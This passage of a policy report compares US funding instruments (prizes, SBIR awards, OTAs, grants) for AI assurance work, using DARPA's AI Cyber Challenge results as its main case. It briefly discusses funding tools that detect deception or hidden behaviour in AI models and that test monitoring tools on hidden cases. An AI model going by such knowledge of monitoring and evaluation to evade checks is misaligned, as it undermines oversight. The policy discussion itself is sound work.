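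Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% and patched 25%. The average patch took 45 minutes. Each successful task cost about $152 in computing, excluding the prizes and the cost of building the systems.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that outside engineers reproduced 27 issues, although some turned out not to be security problems. For example, one program's documentation already warns users to expect the kind of errors the systems reported.

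The scores measured reliability at least as much as research quality. Trail of Bits and Theori both stopped scoring partway through, probably after a single large program filled their disks. Zhang and colleagues tested what simpler methods could have done. Fuzzing, a standard technique that feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes, found 34 of the 63 flaws on its own. A general-purpose coding agent given proof of each flaw patched 33. A team that had run methods like these without breakdowns could have finished in the top three. (Several of the researchers worked on competing systems or for the organizers, which gave them unusually good data but also an interest in the contest's reputation.)

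This may have suited DARPA, which wanted systems that work on real software, because a system that crashes is little use. But an agency that wants a new idea rather than a dependable product could easily give its prize to the wrong team. It should reward the idea separately, for example with a prize for solving the hardest cases.

Automatic scoring can also miss errors. About 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, reports that a later manual review of 630 AI-written patches found 20–40% were wrong despite passing every automatic check. A contest for AI monitoring tools would need expert reviewers for the same reason, and the agency should budget for them.

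### From released code to working tools

The prize let DARPA require finalists to publish their code, which it normally couldn't do under SBIR. The rules required teams to release it within two weeks of the final, except for software that a team already owned or had bought. Four teams released their systems on the day DARPA announced the results, and the others followed.

*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) found that outsiders still couldn't use most of the code the seven teams had released. Many of the systems depended on the contest's own cloud infrastructure. Chin and colleagues, some of them members of Team Atlanta, built a common framework that lets the systems run elsewhere. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) took over hosting the framework in April.

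DARPA could have reduced this problem by holding back part of each prize until an outside engineer had installed the system and run it on a new program. An agency running a contest for evaluation tools should do the same. It should also limit computing costs, because each finalist had $85,000 for cloud computing, far more than small software projects have.

The systems have since found many more flaws. Woeste reports that FuzzingBrain, the fourth-placed team's system, has found 62 in 26 programs, and that the programs' maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Team Atlanta has found 25 using the new framework, and 42-b3yond-6ug has found 22, including 12 in Linux and related components. Most of the SBIR awards for AI assurance have no public results this good. However, the original teams obtained most of these results with their own systems, so the results are weaker evidence of how many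 other organizations have adopted the tools.

The extra $1.4 million was for teams to integrate their technology into software that matters for critical infrastructure. DARPA was right to pay for this separately, since teams have little financial reason to help new users once the competition is over, but the amount was less than 5% of the original prizes.

AIxCC is good evidence that a well-funded contest can attract strong teams and produce useful public software. It doesn't prove that prizes work better than SBIR awards, because DARPA never made the SBIR awards. The contest also had help that most agencies couldn't expect, including free model credits from AI companies and a venue at one of the world's largest hacking conferences. Its target was also clear, because an agency can plant a known flaw in a program and check whether an entrant finds it, but nobody knows how to plant a realistic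 tendency to deceive in every kind of AI model.

### What a grant lets a lab do

A grant suits work whose result nobody can specify in advance. The lab proposes a question and a method, and the agency pays the lab's allowable costs even if the result is negative. The lab normally decides what to publish.

The Uniform Guidance, the government-wide rules for grants, generally lets the lab own the papers and software it produces. The government gets a free license to use them for federal purposes and to let others do so. This license lets an agency give the code to another evaluator, but the agency would have to add a separate duty to keep test questions secret.

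A grant gives the agency much less control over what it receives. The agency can require progress reports and refuse to fund another year, but it can't easily turn a grant for studying deception into an order for a working deception detector.

Grants are also less generous than they appear in the three-stage example. They normally pay no profit, so a lab can't build up reserves from them. A lab that has never negotiated an overhead rate can generally add 15% to most of its direct costs, which may not be enough to cover overheads such as rent and accounting. An organization that spends $1 million or more of federal money in a year needs a special audit. The agency may also end a grant early if it no longer fits the agency's priorities. The lab would recover its costs up to that point but might have to lay off its researchers.

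The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the most likely source of grants for general research of this kind. Its Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace program, which was open to proposals in 2025, covers the security of computer systems, including those that use AI. In 2023 NSF also launched a narrower program, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with the charity Open Philanthropy. That program invited proposals only in 2023 and 2024, so a lab looking for money now would probably have to apply to the broader one, after checking that the call is still open.

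### Combining the instruments

An agency doesn't have to use one instrument for the whole project. In the three-stage example, it could reimburse the lab for stages 1 and 2 and offer a $2.2 million prize for completing stage 3. Its expected cost would be

$0.3 million + (0.8 × $0.5 million) + (0.24 × $2.2 million) ≈ $1.23 million.

This is almost the same as the cost of the single prize, but the lab's largest loss falls from $1.7 million to $0.9 million. The lab still has a strong reason to finish.

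The Army has used prizes to find firms for SBIR contracts. The U.S. Army's *Army leverages Army SBIR and xTech prize competitions to secure AI pipeline* reports that the xTechPrime competition led to two SBIR awards, worth almost $4 million in total, that supported Project Linchpin, the Army's system for developing and supplying AI models. The Army then took a similar approach with a contest on defending AI systems against attack. The firms get cash and feedback from possible users, which may help them write a better proposal.

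A prize followed by a prototype OTA could work even better for a monitoring tool. An agency might pay ten labs $50,000 each for promising concept papers, then test early versions of their tools on hidden cases. It could offer prototype OTAs to the best two and a production award to whichever tool worked better in real use. The small early prizes would let a lab take part without risking its survival, and the later contract would offer the kind of reward that Che and colleagues recommend. The agency should announce all three steps at the start and have its lawyers confirm that the contest meets the competition requirement for follow-on production. Otherwise it might have to hold another competition before buying the tool.

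Grants can fund the research that a prize contest builds on. If a university publishes a new way to detect hidden behavior, several firms can turn it into tools and compete on how well those tools work. The university wouldn't have to become a contractor, and the agency wouldn't have to choose a supplier before it knew whether the method worked.

### Which instrument suits which product

The table compares the routes on the three tests from the opening section. The speeds come from different programs and years, so small differences between them mean little.

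| Instrument | Speed | Government control over the result | Burden on a small lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR contract | Often slow for new research, but quick for an order under an existing agreement | High: the agency specifies what it will receive | High, especially if the contract reimburses costs |
| Prototype OTA | About six months to an award at DIU | High, if the agency negotiates the rights it needs | Moderate: a short first submission, then negotiation without standard terms |
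| Research OTA | Little evidence | Moderate and negotiable | Can be high, because the lab may have to share the cost |
| SBIR award | About five months to a typical award, with a further wait before Phase II | Moderate: the agency can choose the topic, but the firm can keep its data from outsiders | Moderate for an eligible company; closed to nonprofits as award holders |
| Prize competition | Entrants can start at once, but AIxCC took two years to finish | High over the test and release of the results, low over the method | Little paperwork, but a large financial risk unless the agency pays early |
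| Grant | Probably seven or eight months at NSF or NIH | Low | Moderate: a full proposal and cost records, but little financial risk |

A prototype OTA suits an evaluation suite that an agency wants to keep secret. The agency can pay for finding planted flaws and make a follow-on award for keeping the questions up to date. A prize is harder to use because judges would need a reliable way to tell good questions from bad ones, which is much of what the agency is trying to buy. A grant is a better choice for a public suite that the whole field will use.

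An agency that needs a red-team report on one system by a set date should normally place an order under a standing FAR agreement. A prize for each flaw found could add to this work, but it wouldn't show that anyone had searched the rest of the system carefully.

A monitoring tool is the best candidate for a prize, since the agency can run every entry on the same hidden test cases. The agency should follow the contest with a prototype OTA, because a tool that wins on those cases may still fail on the agency's network. A company that already sells its tool to businesses could use an open SBIR topic instead.

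Grants are the best fit for research that aims at general findings. An agency can add a prize if it can define success exactly, as DARPA did when it asked for predictions within 5% of a model's measured performance. Without the grant, the prize would mostly attract researchers whose salaries were already paid by someone else.
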